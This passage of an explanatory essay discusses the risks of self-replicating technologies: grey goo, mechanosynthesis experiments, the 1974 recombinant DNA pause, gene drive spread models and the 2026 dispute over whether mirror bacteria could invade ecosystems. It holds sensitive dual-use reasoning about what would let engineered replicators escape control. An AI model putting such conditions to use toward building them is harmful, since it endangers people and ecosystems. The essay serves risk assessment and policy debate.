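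The argument is convincing about accidents, because a factory without these abilities would not acquire all of them through a fault. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank that Freitas and Merkle quote, also sees no risk that molecular manufacturing could create goo by accident. The argument is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because Drexler accepts that physical law allows runaway replicators and relies on nobody having a good reason to do the difficult engineering. The Center suggests that blackmailers might have a reason, as might hobbyists like those who write computer viruses for the challenge. Freitas and Merkle, like Phoenix and Drexler, want governments to ban such machines.

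Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons that do not copy themselves were the greater danger, because they would be easier to build than goo and more likely to attract military funding. Nanofactories could make them in huge numbers, and could first make more nanofactories. Drexler had calculated that a molecular manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, fast enough to turn a one-kilogram factory into a thousand tonnes of factories within six hours. But if making each kilogram took 100 megajoules, the last doubling would draw about 50 gigawatts, the output of 50 large power stations. A country could still arm itself alarmingly fast, but supplies of power and purified materials would limit its speed, and other governments might notice the demand for both.

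### Could the machines work at all?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, he imagined an assembler with tiny fingers that put every atom in its place. He argued that the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for enough of them to fit around a reaction, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Chemical & Engineering News later printed an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

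Drexler replied that no assembler design had such fingers. A machine would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes also work without fingers. Smalley responded that enzymes work in water, and that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that assemblers that depended on enzymes would have the same limits, while dry ones would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

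Drexler meant dry machines. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, so a chemist has to choose ingredients that react only in the right places. A machine that controlled where every molecule went could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Drexler expected it to carry out around a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

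The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) records that many workshop participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their full report in July 2004, and The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) summed it up as "No grey goo apocalypse likely". The report gave more weight to the risks of nanoparticles, tiny grains of ordinary materials that might harm health or the environment. It recommended a ban on making them in free form until researchers knew more.

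### What researchers could build by 2026

Experiments have since tested part of Smalley's argument. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, uses an upside-down version of the scanning tunnelling microscope. The standard instrument moves a sharp needle across a flat surface and maps the atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. In the company's version, tall molecules stand on a silicon wafer, and a flat-topped silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule acts as both the needle and a tool for changing the chip. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 overview of the work, lists Freitas and Merkle among the contributors.

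*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes how the team first used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they then added carbon. Their tool is a three-legged molecule with a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped by iodine. They use a voltage to remove the iodine, leaving the carbon ready to react. Then they switch the voltage off and bring the chip and the molecule together in steps of less than half the length of the carbon pair. When the carbon bonds to the chip, they pull the chip and the molecule apart, and the carbon pair breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip. They do this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

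The team placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent, and arranged nine pairs in an X. They also attached new pairs to earlier ones to make four-carbon chains. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so all four would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

Smalley was wrong to rule out precise chemistry by mechanical positioning, at least for these reactions, which need neither water nor enzymes. His warning about unintended reactions was more accurate. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind only 54 percent of the time, and in many of the other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The company's two teams changed the conditions to deal with this, as Drexler had suggested. Cowie and colleagues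 prepared the surface so that the carbon could attach only at chosen spots. Blue and colleagues wanted to remove silicon, so they redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing a germanium atom with carbon. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Very few reactions are reliable so far, so that part of the dispute remains open.

None of this is close to a replicator. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, while Freitas's smallest machine has 70 million. To have even a 50 percent chance of placing that many one by one without a mistake, a machine could fail only about once in 100 million steps, though it could fail more often if it could find and repair its mistakes. The best success rate for placing carbon so far is 97 percent. Each tool molecule delivers its carbon only once, and chemists have to make the tools by ordinary methods. The apparatus makes none of its own parts, so its closure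 is zero.

Researchers have made more progress in planning a nanofactory than in building one. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that set out to design a working nanofactory, calls a 2025 publication the first known attempt to describe comprehensively how experiments could lead to one.

### Life as a precedent

Living cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, and they have already covered the planet, so no law of nature prevents replicators from transforming one. Nielsen argues that something like grey goo has happened at least twice, first when life began and again when microbes filled the air with oxygen. Nielsen also finds it plausible that someone could one day create goo that is easy to make and hard to stop.

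But both changes were extremely slow. Life began at least 3.5 billion years ago, and plants spread over the land only in the last half billion years. Oxygen began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. Many geologists think microbes had already been producing it for hundreds of millions of years, but iron and volcanic gases had used it up.

The delay had little to do with how fast cells can divide. By the same calculation that gave two hours for goo, the descendants of a bacterium that weighed 10⁻¹⁵ kg and doubled every 20 minutes would match the mass of all living things after 102 doublings, or 34 hours. No bacterium has come anywhere near that mass, because each kind can digest only certain foods and needs the right temperature and acidity, and other organisms eat it. Even where sunlight and water are plentiful, one missing nutrient can limit growth, as a lack of iron does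 for plankton in parts of the open ocean.

To escape these limits, goo would have to digest nearly everything, survive nearly everywhere and be inedible. In more than three billion years, evolution has not produced an organism that does all three. That is some evidence that the combination is hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that it is impossible, because evolution can only modify what already exists and has never produced organisms that build with diamond. An engineer could in principle combine all three abilities in one design from the start. How fast the goo spread would then depend on its copying time and food supply, and the billions of years over which life evolved would be a poor guide to how long people had to respond.

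## What have genetic engineering and gene drives shown about technologies that copy themselves?

Genetic engineers change the genes of organisms that already copy themselves, whereas the makers of nanomachines would have to build a replicator from scratch. Biologists have been putting foreign genes into bacteria for half a century and have been experimenting for about a decade with gene drives based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, so worries about self-replication can be checked against experience.

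### The pause of 1974

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into the bacterium *E. coli*, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The genes worked, and the bacteria copied them along with their own DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off further work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) that contained genes from a tumour virus, after a colleague worried that it might get into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

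In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. A new gene could multiply as its host divided, and it could also jump to other hosts because *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The group feared that such a gene might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects.

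Berg and the other signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any data existed. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in science.

### Weakened bacteria

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under strict rules. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk. It set out four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks, filtered exhaust air and a shower at every exit. A few experiments still seemed too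 dangerous to do, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The organizers put most weight on biological barriers, which meant using bacteria too delicate to survive in nature and carrier DNA that could multiply only in particular hosts. Airlocks reduce the number of organisms that escape, while weakened hosts reduce the number of successors each escapee leaves. If that average, R, is below one, then N escapees and all their descendants add up to

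N / (1 − R)

If each bacterium produces an average of 0.5 new ones (R = 0.5), a thousand escaped bacteria lead to a total of about two thousand, including the original thousand, before the line dies out. If R is above one, the total has no such limit, and a single escape may be enough to start a lasting population.

The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in July 1976. For riskier experiments, researchers had to use strains of which only one bacterium in 100 million, on average, would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so spilling it would still leave about 10,000 survivors. The strains were safe only if those survivors also failed to multiply.

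According to the National Library of Medicine's history, experience had shown within a few years that the dangers were minimal. The guidelines allowed for changes as researchers learned more, and none of the bills American legislators proposed in the 1970s passed. Drug companies have sold insulin from engineered bacteria since 1982, and they grow the bacteria in tanks that hold thousands of litres.

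### Were the engineered organisms simply less fit?

Most engineered bacteria were probably at a disadvantage against their unmodified competitors. A bacterium that makes human insulin uses energy and materials on something that does it no good. If this reduces its growth by 1 percent per generation, its numbers relative to its competitors fall by half in about 69 generations, which can take bacteria only days. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was also unlikely to settle in the human bowel, even before anyone altered it.

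But researchers deliberately chose feeble organisms for the riskier work, so the safety record shows that weakened bacteria stayed weak, not that foreign genes always weaken their hosts. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues admitted that very little was known about whether recombinant DNA would help or harm its hosts in nature. Some genes clearly help. Resistance to an antibiotic gives bacteria a great advantage inside a patient taking that antibiotic, and adding resistance genes to bacteria was one of the first experiments on the 1974 list. Whether an engineered organism is less fit depends on what the new gene does and where the organism ends up.

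A gene drive gets round this protection, because it can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it.

### How a gene drive spreads

Animals have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. If one copy is altered, about half the offspring inherit the alteration. A gene that does nothing useful therefore tends to stay as rare as it started, and a harmful one disappears.

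A gene drive raises its odds of being inherited by copying itself in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. It cuts the ordinary copy of its target gene, and the cell repairs the break using the drive as a template. Those cells then have two copies of the drive instead of one, so nearly all of the animal's offspring can inherit it. The drive relies on its host for everything else, including food, cells and a mate. It uses up only the ordinary copies of one gene in animals that can breed with its carriers.

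In the ideal case the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the copying never fails, that the drive does no harm and that animals mate at random. An animal passes on an ordinary copy only if it inherited ordinary copies from both parents. If q is the share of ordinary copies in the population, the chance of this is q × q, so the share is squared in every generation:

qₙ = q₀^(2ⁿ)

If 1 percent of the copies are drives in the first generation born after a release, q₀ is 0.99. The drive's share roughly doubles at first, to 2, 4 and 8 percent. Nine generations later, q is 0.99⁵¹², or 0.6 percent, and the drive's share has passed 99 percent.

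Engineers can't make a gene drive spread faster than its host reproduces, so how sudden the change is depends on the species. Nine generations take nine months in an insect that breeds every month, nine years in an animal that breeds once a year, and more than two centuries in a species with 25-year generations.

Every assumption in the ideal case also overstates how fast a drive would spread. Real drives sometimes fail to copy themselves, and carriers may have fewer offspring. Some animals have versions of the gene that the drive cannot cut. Mosquitoes mate near where they live rather than across a whole continent, so the drive has to spread from place to place. Starting with 1 percent of a large wild population would also require breeding and releasing an enormous number of insects.

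### Resistance slows a drive but may not stop it

Soon after the first CRISPR drives, several research groups found that resistance could be a serious obstacle. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut without using the drive as a template, which usually changes the target site slightly, so the drive can no longer recognize it. Some articles suggested that resistance would keep drives from spreading in the wild, or could even act as a safeguard for experiments.

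Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, used a mathematical model to check this. The model has three versions of the gene: ordinary, drive and resistant. It also has two key parameters. P is the chance that a cut ends with a new copy of the drive, and f is the number of offspring that carriers have compared with ordinary animals. While the drive is rare, nearly every carrier has a single copy, which it passes to a share (1 + P)/2 of its eggs or sperm where an ordinary gene would reach half. The drive's inheritance is therefore 1 + P times the normal rate, and it spreads if

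f(1 + P) > 1

The left side is the drive's reproduction number while it is rare. In published experiments, P ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. A drive with the lowest P can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by a quarter, and one with the highest P can spread even if it reduces them by almost half.

In the model, every failed copy becomes a resistant gene that does its carrier no harm. Resistant genes accumulate as the drive spreads and eventually displace it, because the drive reduces its carriers' offspring and they don't. The table compares the ideal drive with one that copies itself half the time and reduces its carriers' offspring by 10 percent. Both columns are for a very large population with random mating.

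| Generation | Ideal drive | Drive with P = 0.5 and f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 2% |
| 6 | 47% | 6% |
| 9 | 99% | 12% |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 23% |
| 18 | Almost 100% | 35% (its peak) |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 21% |

The weaker drive takes twice as long to reach a peak only about a third as high, and then it declines. Even so, spreading to a third of a wild species is a large effect for a drive that might have escaped by accident. The ordinary gene does not return after the decline, because resistant versions have largely replaced it. Noble and colleagues also tried a very poor drive with a P of 0.15, which gives a reproduction number of only 1.035. Even that drive altered most of the population on average, counting the resistant genes it left behind.

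Small releases of gene-drive carriers can fail by chance, because the few carriers may die before they breed. In simulations of 500 animals, releasing ten carriers almost guaranteed that the drive would take hold. Chance matters more in mosquitoes because they have large broods, and the study's formula gives an equivalent number of about 30 for the main African malaria mosquito.

Resistance that already exists in the wild did not help much. More than half of the genes had to be resistant before the release to keep the average peak below 10 percent. A survey of flour beetles had found resistance of about 10 percent on average, and at most 37.5 percent.

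The team divided the 500 animals into five groups and released 15 carriers into one of them. In the most worrying result, a moderately efficient drive was virtually certain to invade at least one more group when a single animal moved between groups about once every two generations. An island would therefore be a poor place to contain a field trial if a mosquito occasionally left by boat.

Nobody has tested these predictions in the wild. The model leaves out local ecology and the difficulty some laboratory strains have in mating with wild animals. It also covers only drives that alter a population, not those meant to wipe one out, which might eliminate their hosts locally before reaching the next group. The exact peaks are therefore uncertain, but leaving out those details is unlikely to overturn the main finding, which needs only a reproduction number above one and occasional migrants.

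### Choosing where the tipping point lies

The drives in the model can start from a handful of animals. Researchers can also design a drive that spreads only if it is common to begin with. Suppose an engineered strain breeds normally with its own kind, but all its offspring with wild animals die. A rare engineered animal almost always meets a wild mate and leaves no descendants, whereas a common one usually meets its own kind. If the engineered share is p and the wild share is q, matings within each kind occur in proportion to p² and q², so in the next generation

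p′ / q′ = (p / q)²

The ratio between the two strains is squared every generation, so the engineered strain spreads if it starts at more than half of the population and declines if it starts at less. Over four generations, a starting share of 60 percent grows to 69, 84, 96 and then 99.8 percent, while a starting share of 40 percent shrinks to 31, 16, 4 and then 0.2 percent.

The threshold falls to one third if engineered pairs leave twice as many offspring as wild pairs, and rises to two thirds if they leave half as many.

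A strain like this could spread through one valley but not the next, because the few animals that crossed the hills would be far below the threshold there. People could also reverse the change by releasing enough wild animals to push the engineered share back below one half. But to establish the strain, they would have to breed and release about as many animals as already live in the valley, which is possible on a small island but hardly across a continent.

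Other drives, which Noble and colleagues call "self-exhausting", fade out, while self-propagating drives can keep spreading as long as their carriers mate with wild animals. One way to make a drive fade out is to have its copying depend on a second gene, a helper that is inherited normally, so that the drive multiplies only in animals that have both. If animals with the helper have 10 percent fewer offspring, the helper's share of the population halves about every seven generations, and the drive's reproduction number eventually falls below one. The helper is like the vitamin parts of the lunar factory, which cannot keep copying itself unless somebody keeps sending them.

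The tipping point for gene drives depends partly on their design. The designs that are easiest to control are also the most expensive to use over a large area, because people have to do more of the spreading. Malaria researchers have a strong reason to prefer self-propagating drives, since the disease covers much of a continent and money for fighting it is short. Noble's team thought these drives were best suited to goals like this, which involve reaching every wild population of a species.

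### Why gene drives are still in the laboratory

The first CRISPR gene drives, in yeast and fruit flies, date from 2015. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Fighting malaria* (2017) described a West African village that might host the world's first gene drive release. No such release has happened there or anywhere else. SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (November 2026) described gene drive research as only "nearing Africa".

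Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, breeds gene drive mosquitoes in closed laboratories in Europe and the United States, and has none in Africa. In March 2026, it hoped to begin field trials by 2030 in an African country with malaria (*Common questions about gene drive, answered*, 2026). Its *Inside the science* (2026), published a month later, lists extensive safety studies, a review by national regulators, engagement with local communities and the agreement of the relevant authorities as requirements before any trial.

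Some of the obstacles are technical. In cages and large indoor enclosures, releasing modest numbers of gene-drive mosquitoes has sharply reduced populations, often very quickly, according to Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos*. But a drive spreads only among animals that interbreed, and four mosquito species carry most of Africa's malaria. Eliminating one would do little good where another does most of the biting.

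Researchers in Tanzania want to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria rather than eliminate the mosquitoes. In December 2025, they and their European partners announced a locally made strain that blocks the parasite (Swiss TPH, *Scientists Achieve Landmark Breakthrough in the Fight Against Malaria*, 2025). It uses molecules that occur naturally in frogs and honeybees (Imperial College London, *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*). The strain is compatible with a gene drive, but the researchers keep the drive in a separate strain. They plan to test the malaria-blocking change on its own first (Imperial College London, *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*). Trials of a full gene drive would be the last of three stages.

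The timetable is uncertain. In June 2026 Dickson Lwetoijera, who leads the research at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute, said that a release could be considered in five to seven years, or 2031 to 2033. Nation's *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria* gives an earlier date for the same programme. AllAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that the team has chosen Ukerewe Island as a suitable pilot site.

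Politics can stop even a project that doesn't use a gene drive. In August 2025 Target Malaria released a small number of mosquitoes in Burkina Faso that were modified to produce mostly male offspring but had no drive. The biosafety and environmental authorities and the local community had approved the project, but the government ordered it to suspend its work. In Uganda the consortium works with strains that have no drive and has no releases planned. Equatorial Guinea, however, recently partnered with the University of California Malaria Initiative and is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy.

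Releases are legally difficult because mosquitoes cross borders, and a government can approve a release on its own territory but cannot consent for its neighbours. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms with 173 member states plus the European Union, includes guidance on gene drives. Its members met in Yerevan in October 2026 as part of a UN biodiversity conference, which adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

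Gene drives show that a technology can spread by itself and still take many years to reach its first use. Before a release, a drive needs funding, laboratories, permits and public trust, just as a new medicine does. If Tanzania's estimate holds, at least sixteen years will pass between the first CRISPR drives and the first release, although the drive might then spread through the local mosquitoes in only a few years. If the technology works, the delay would mean more deaths from malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children.

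Careful staging also has a limit, because researchers can learn how a self-propagating drive behaves in the wild only by releasing it. The early trials in Tanzania would test only whether the modified mosquitoes block malaria and whether they are safe. According to Noble's model, even a small trial of a self-propagating drive could become permanent. Ending a trial early would be much easier with a drive that fades out or one that spreads only if it starts in a large share of the population.

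The slow pace also depends on every laboratory choosing to wait. A self-propagating drive can start without a factory or millions of customers, and if the model is right, a few dozen escaped mosquitoes might be enough. Noble and colleagues therefore suggested that laboratories avoid building such drives in regions where the target species lives wild. That advice is awkward for malaria research, because African governments and scientists understandably want to do the work in their own countries, where the mosquitoes are.

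## Could mirror bacteria spread without check?

A gene drive can spread only among animals that breed with its carriers, but a mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image molecules, would not depend on any one species. Some biologists fear that it could infect a large share of all plants and animals. Nobody has made one. It could spread unchecked only if it reproduced faster than it died, and researchers published conflicting answers in 2026 about whether it would.

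### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but turning one will never make it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, from the Greek word for hand. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, Louis Pasteur discovered it in the late 1840s while studying a puzzling substance from wine sediment. He sorted its crystals into two mirror-image shapes and found that they affected light differently.

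Many molecules can take two mirror-image forms, and living things mostly use only one of them. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA consists of right-handed building blocks. Handedness matters because molecules in a cell recognize each other by shape, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit, just as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. Mirror-image glucose, for example, tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because the body's enzymes cannot break it down (Zhu, 2025, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*).

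Chemists already make mirror-image proteins and DNA, which last longer in the body than the natural versions. Researchers are developing dozens of them as possible medicines. These molecules cannot copy themselves, but a mirror bacterium could. All its molecules would be reversed, so they would still fit one another, and with suitable food it should live and divide like an ordinary bacterium. It could not arise naturally, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026).

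Most estimates put the first mirror organism 10 to 30 years away, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The geneticist George Church is an outlier, and has suggested that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start work on one. Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China, gives no date but considers a mirror organism well beyond present-day science. Biologists have not yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

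### The warning of December 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted the danger was serious.

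The argument that mirror bacteria could spread unchecked starts with infection. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them, recognizing them largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps start the production of antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. If the same were true of a whole mirror bacterium, it might multiply inside many kinds of animal without being adapted to any of them. Plants could have the same weakness, because mirror molecules would not fit their immune receptors, according to TSL, a plant research laboratory.

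David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford and one of the 38, has compared the effect to everyone having a set of severe immune deficiencies specific to mirror bacteria. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, Relman and others found that children born with comparable immune defects die in early childhood, even with antibiotics and other treatment.

Outside the body, viruses called phages and single-celled predators kill large numbers of bacteria. Adamala and colleagues were confident that natural phages could not infect a mirror bacterium. They were less sure about predators and the antibiotics that other microbes produce, but thought that many of these might fail too. Mirror bacteria could then persist in soil and water and keep infecting people, animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction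 of plant and animal species, including humans.

They did not expect countermeasures to prevent this, because nobody could deploy drugs or resistant crops across whole ecosystems. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection would give some warning but would not remove bacteria that had already spread.

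The evidence on immunity is disputed. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, calls the case for immune evasion weak in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Zhu adds that the sugar chains called glycans vary more in handedness than proteins and DNA do, so a whole mirror bacterium might alert the immune system more than its proteins would alone. Perrin also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. WHO, however, expects only a few existing antibiotics to work, and computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest the same.

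All these experiments used isolated molecules, because there is no mirror bacterium to test. They make immune evasion plausible but do not show how complete it would be.

### Reproducing faster than it dies

A mirror bacterium would spread only if it reproduced faster than it died, however well it evaded its enemies. Its handedness would probably reduce both rates. Fewer predators would mean fewer deaths, but it would also reproduce more slowly because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Molecules with no handedness, such as carbon dioxide, are the same for both kinds of life. Grey goo would have to be inedible and able to eat nearly everything, whereas a mirror bacterium might be nearly inedible but could eat fewer things than its ordinary relatives.

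The table uses invented rates to show how the two effects combine.

| Population | Reproduction per day | Deaths per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bacteria | 1.0 | 1.0 | Steady |
| Mirror bacteria that die just as often | 0.3 | 1.0 | Halves about once a day |
| Mirror bacteria that escape most predators | 0.3 | 0.2 | Doubles about once a week |

At the higher death rate, each mirror cell would leave an average of 0.3 successors, and a million cells would dwindle to one in about 20 days. At the lower rate, each would leave an average of 1.5, so mirror cells would spread even though they reproduce less than a third as fast as the ordinary bacteria around them.

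Growth at these invented rates would be far slower than bacterial growth can be in a laboratory, but it could still end suddenly. A single cell weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kg would have about 7 kg of descendants after a year. If they were scattered over a wide area, people might not notice them. Another year at the same rate would give them ten times the mass of all living things, which is impossible, so the population would have to reach its limits during that second year.

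### The 2026 modelling dispute

*Ecological constraints to mirror life* (Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical models to examine whether mirror bacteria could establish themselves among existing life. The models include three kinds of food: molecules with the handedness of existing life, their mirror images, and molecules with no handedness. Living things constantly produce and recycle the first kind but make almost none of the second, so mirror bacteria would find little food of their own handedness, while their competitors would have plenty of theirs.

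The team tried several settings, including a sealed ecosystem, a tank that is constantly fed and flushed, and infected animal tissue. In the simpler models, ordinary bacteria multiply until food is so scarce that reproduction only just replaces deaths. Mirror bacteria use food without handedness equally well but get less out of the rest, so at that point they reproduce more slowly than the ordinary bacteria. If they also die at the same rate, their numbers must fall. They can spread only if

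deaths avoided > reproduction lost

with both sides measured per cell per day, relative to ordinary bacteria. In the table, mirror bacteria lose 0.7 in reproduction. Those that escape most predators avoid 0.8 in deaths, so they spread. Those that die as often as ordinary bacteria avoid none, so they disappear.

In the first abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri and colleagues called the widespread establishment of mirror organisms "highly unlikely". The revised abstract, online by the end of June, omits that sentence and says only that mirror life "might face severe limitations".

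Deepa Agashe, Damon Binder, Vaughn Cooper, Kevin Esvelt, Richard Lenski and David Relman replied in July 2026 with *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*. All six had also worked on the 2024 technical report. They welcomed the models but objected to the conclusions. Many of the models in the main text assume that mirror and ordinary bacteria die at the same rate. Under that assumption, mirror bacteria are bound to lose if they are worse fed, so those models do not address the main concern, that mirror bacteria would die less often.

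When the modellers added a predator that ate only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria could invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues treated this as a special case that applied mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues replied that heavy losses to enemies are normal. In surface waters, living soils and animal tissue, bacteria often die mainly from phages, predators, rival microbes or immune attack, all of which depend at least partly on molecular handedness.

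The reply is right about the logic. Pla-Mauri and colleagues state in their own supplement that a mirror cell can win despite slower growth if escaping its enemies more than makes up for it. Calling an invasion "highly unlikely" therefore requires an estimate of how many deaths a mirror cell would avoid, but the models take that number as an input rather than estimating it. Agashe and colleagues have not measured it either, but they need less evidence because they claim only that an invasion is plausible.

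They also rejected two supporting arguments from Pla-Mauri and colleagues. The first was that nobody has found a hidden population of organisms with a different biochemistry, which might suggest that such life cannot compete. They called this weak evidence, because ordinary life could not have evolved into mirror life. The second was that diverse ecosystems resist invaders. They replied that this may be true on average, but that invasive species often establish themselves in the tropics, where diversity is high.

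Pla-Mauri and colleagues do not seem to have answered the July comment publicly.

### What evidence would decide it?

The supplement's simplest model, in which all cells compete for one scarce nutrient, shows what researchers would need to measure. Mirror bacteria can invade if

α_m / α_n > δ_m / δ_n

Here α is how quickly a cell takes up the nutrient, δ is its death rate, and m and n stand for mirror and natural. The left side is a mirror cell's feeding rate as a fraction of a natural cell's, and the right side is the same fraction for death rates. A mirror cell that fed at 30 percent of the natural rate could spread only if its death rate were less than 30 percent of the natural one.

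Ecologists can estimate part of the right side now by measuring how many ordinary bacteria die from causes unrelated to handedness, such as drying out or strong sunlight. If such causes accounted for most deaths in most places, the modellers' original conclusion would look much stronger. If phages and predators accounted for nearly all deaths, mirror bacteria could spread even while feeding very badly. Researchers would also need to know whether single-celled predators could kill mirror cells, since a predator might destroy a cell it couldn't digest.

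Participants at a US workshop in September 2025 listed many of the same unknowns, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026): how mirror organisms would compete for food, whether natural predators could eat them, and how quickly immune systems would respond. Some proposed exposing animals, or small pieces of laboratory-grown tissue, to individual mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that immune detection should not be hard to test with a laboratory and some money. The centre is offering grants for experiments of this kind that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

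A strong immune response to a wide range of mirror molecules would greatly weaken the 2024 warning, which depends heavily on infection. A weak response would strengthen the warning, but would not show that the bacteria could survive outdoors. The answer could differ between habitats, and Agashe and colleagues note that infected animals could keep reintroducing mirror bacteria to places where the bacteria could not last on their own. The only complete test would be to release a mirror organism, so any decision about allowing one will have to rest on partial evidence.

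### Where should research stop?

The debate over mirror life began at least a decade before anyone is likely to be able to make it, whereas in 1974 biologists paused experiments they already knew how to do. Few scientists defend the goal of making a mirror organism. In its questions and answers of February 2026, WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits. Mirror bacteria might be used to produce mirror-image medicines, but chemists can make these without the bacteria. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that the risk rises sharply once replication becomes possible, and calls for agreed red lines well before then.

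UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be working on a mirror organism. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have nevertheless named a mirror cell as a goal.

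In a strategy written for RAND, an American research organization, Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might be impossible afterward. They also doubt that governments can wait and adjust the rules as the science develops, since there are few reliable warning signs. They propose that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, above all China, and promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects another country of trying. Secrecy could make each country fear that the other was building a weapon.

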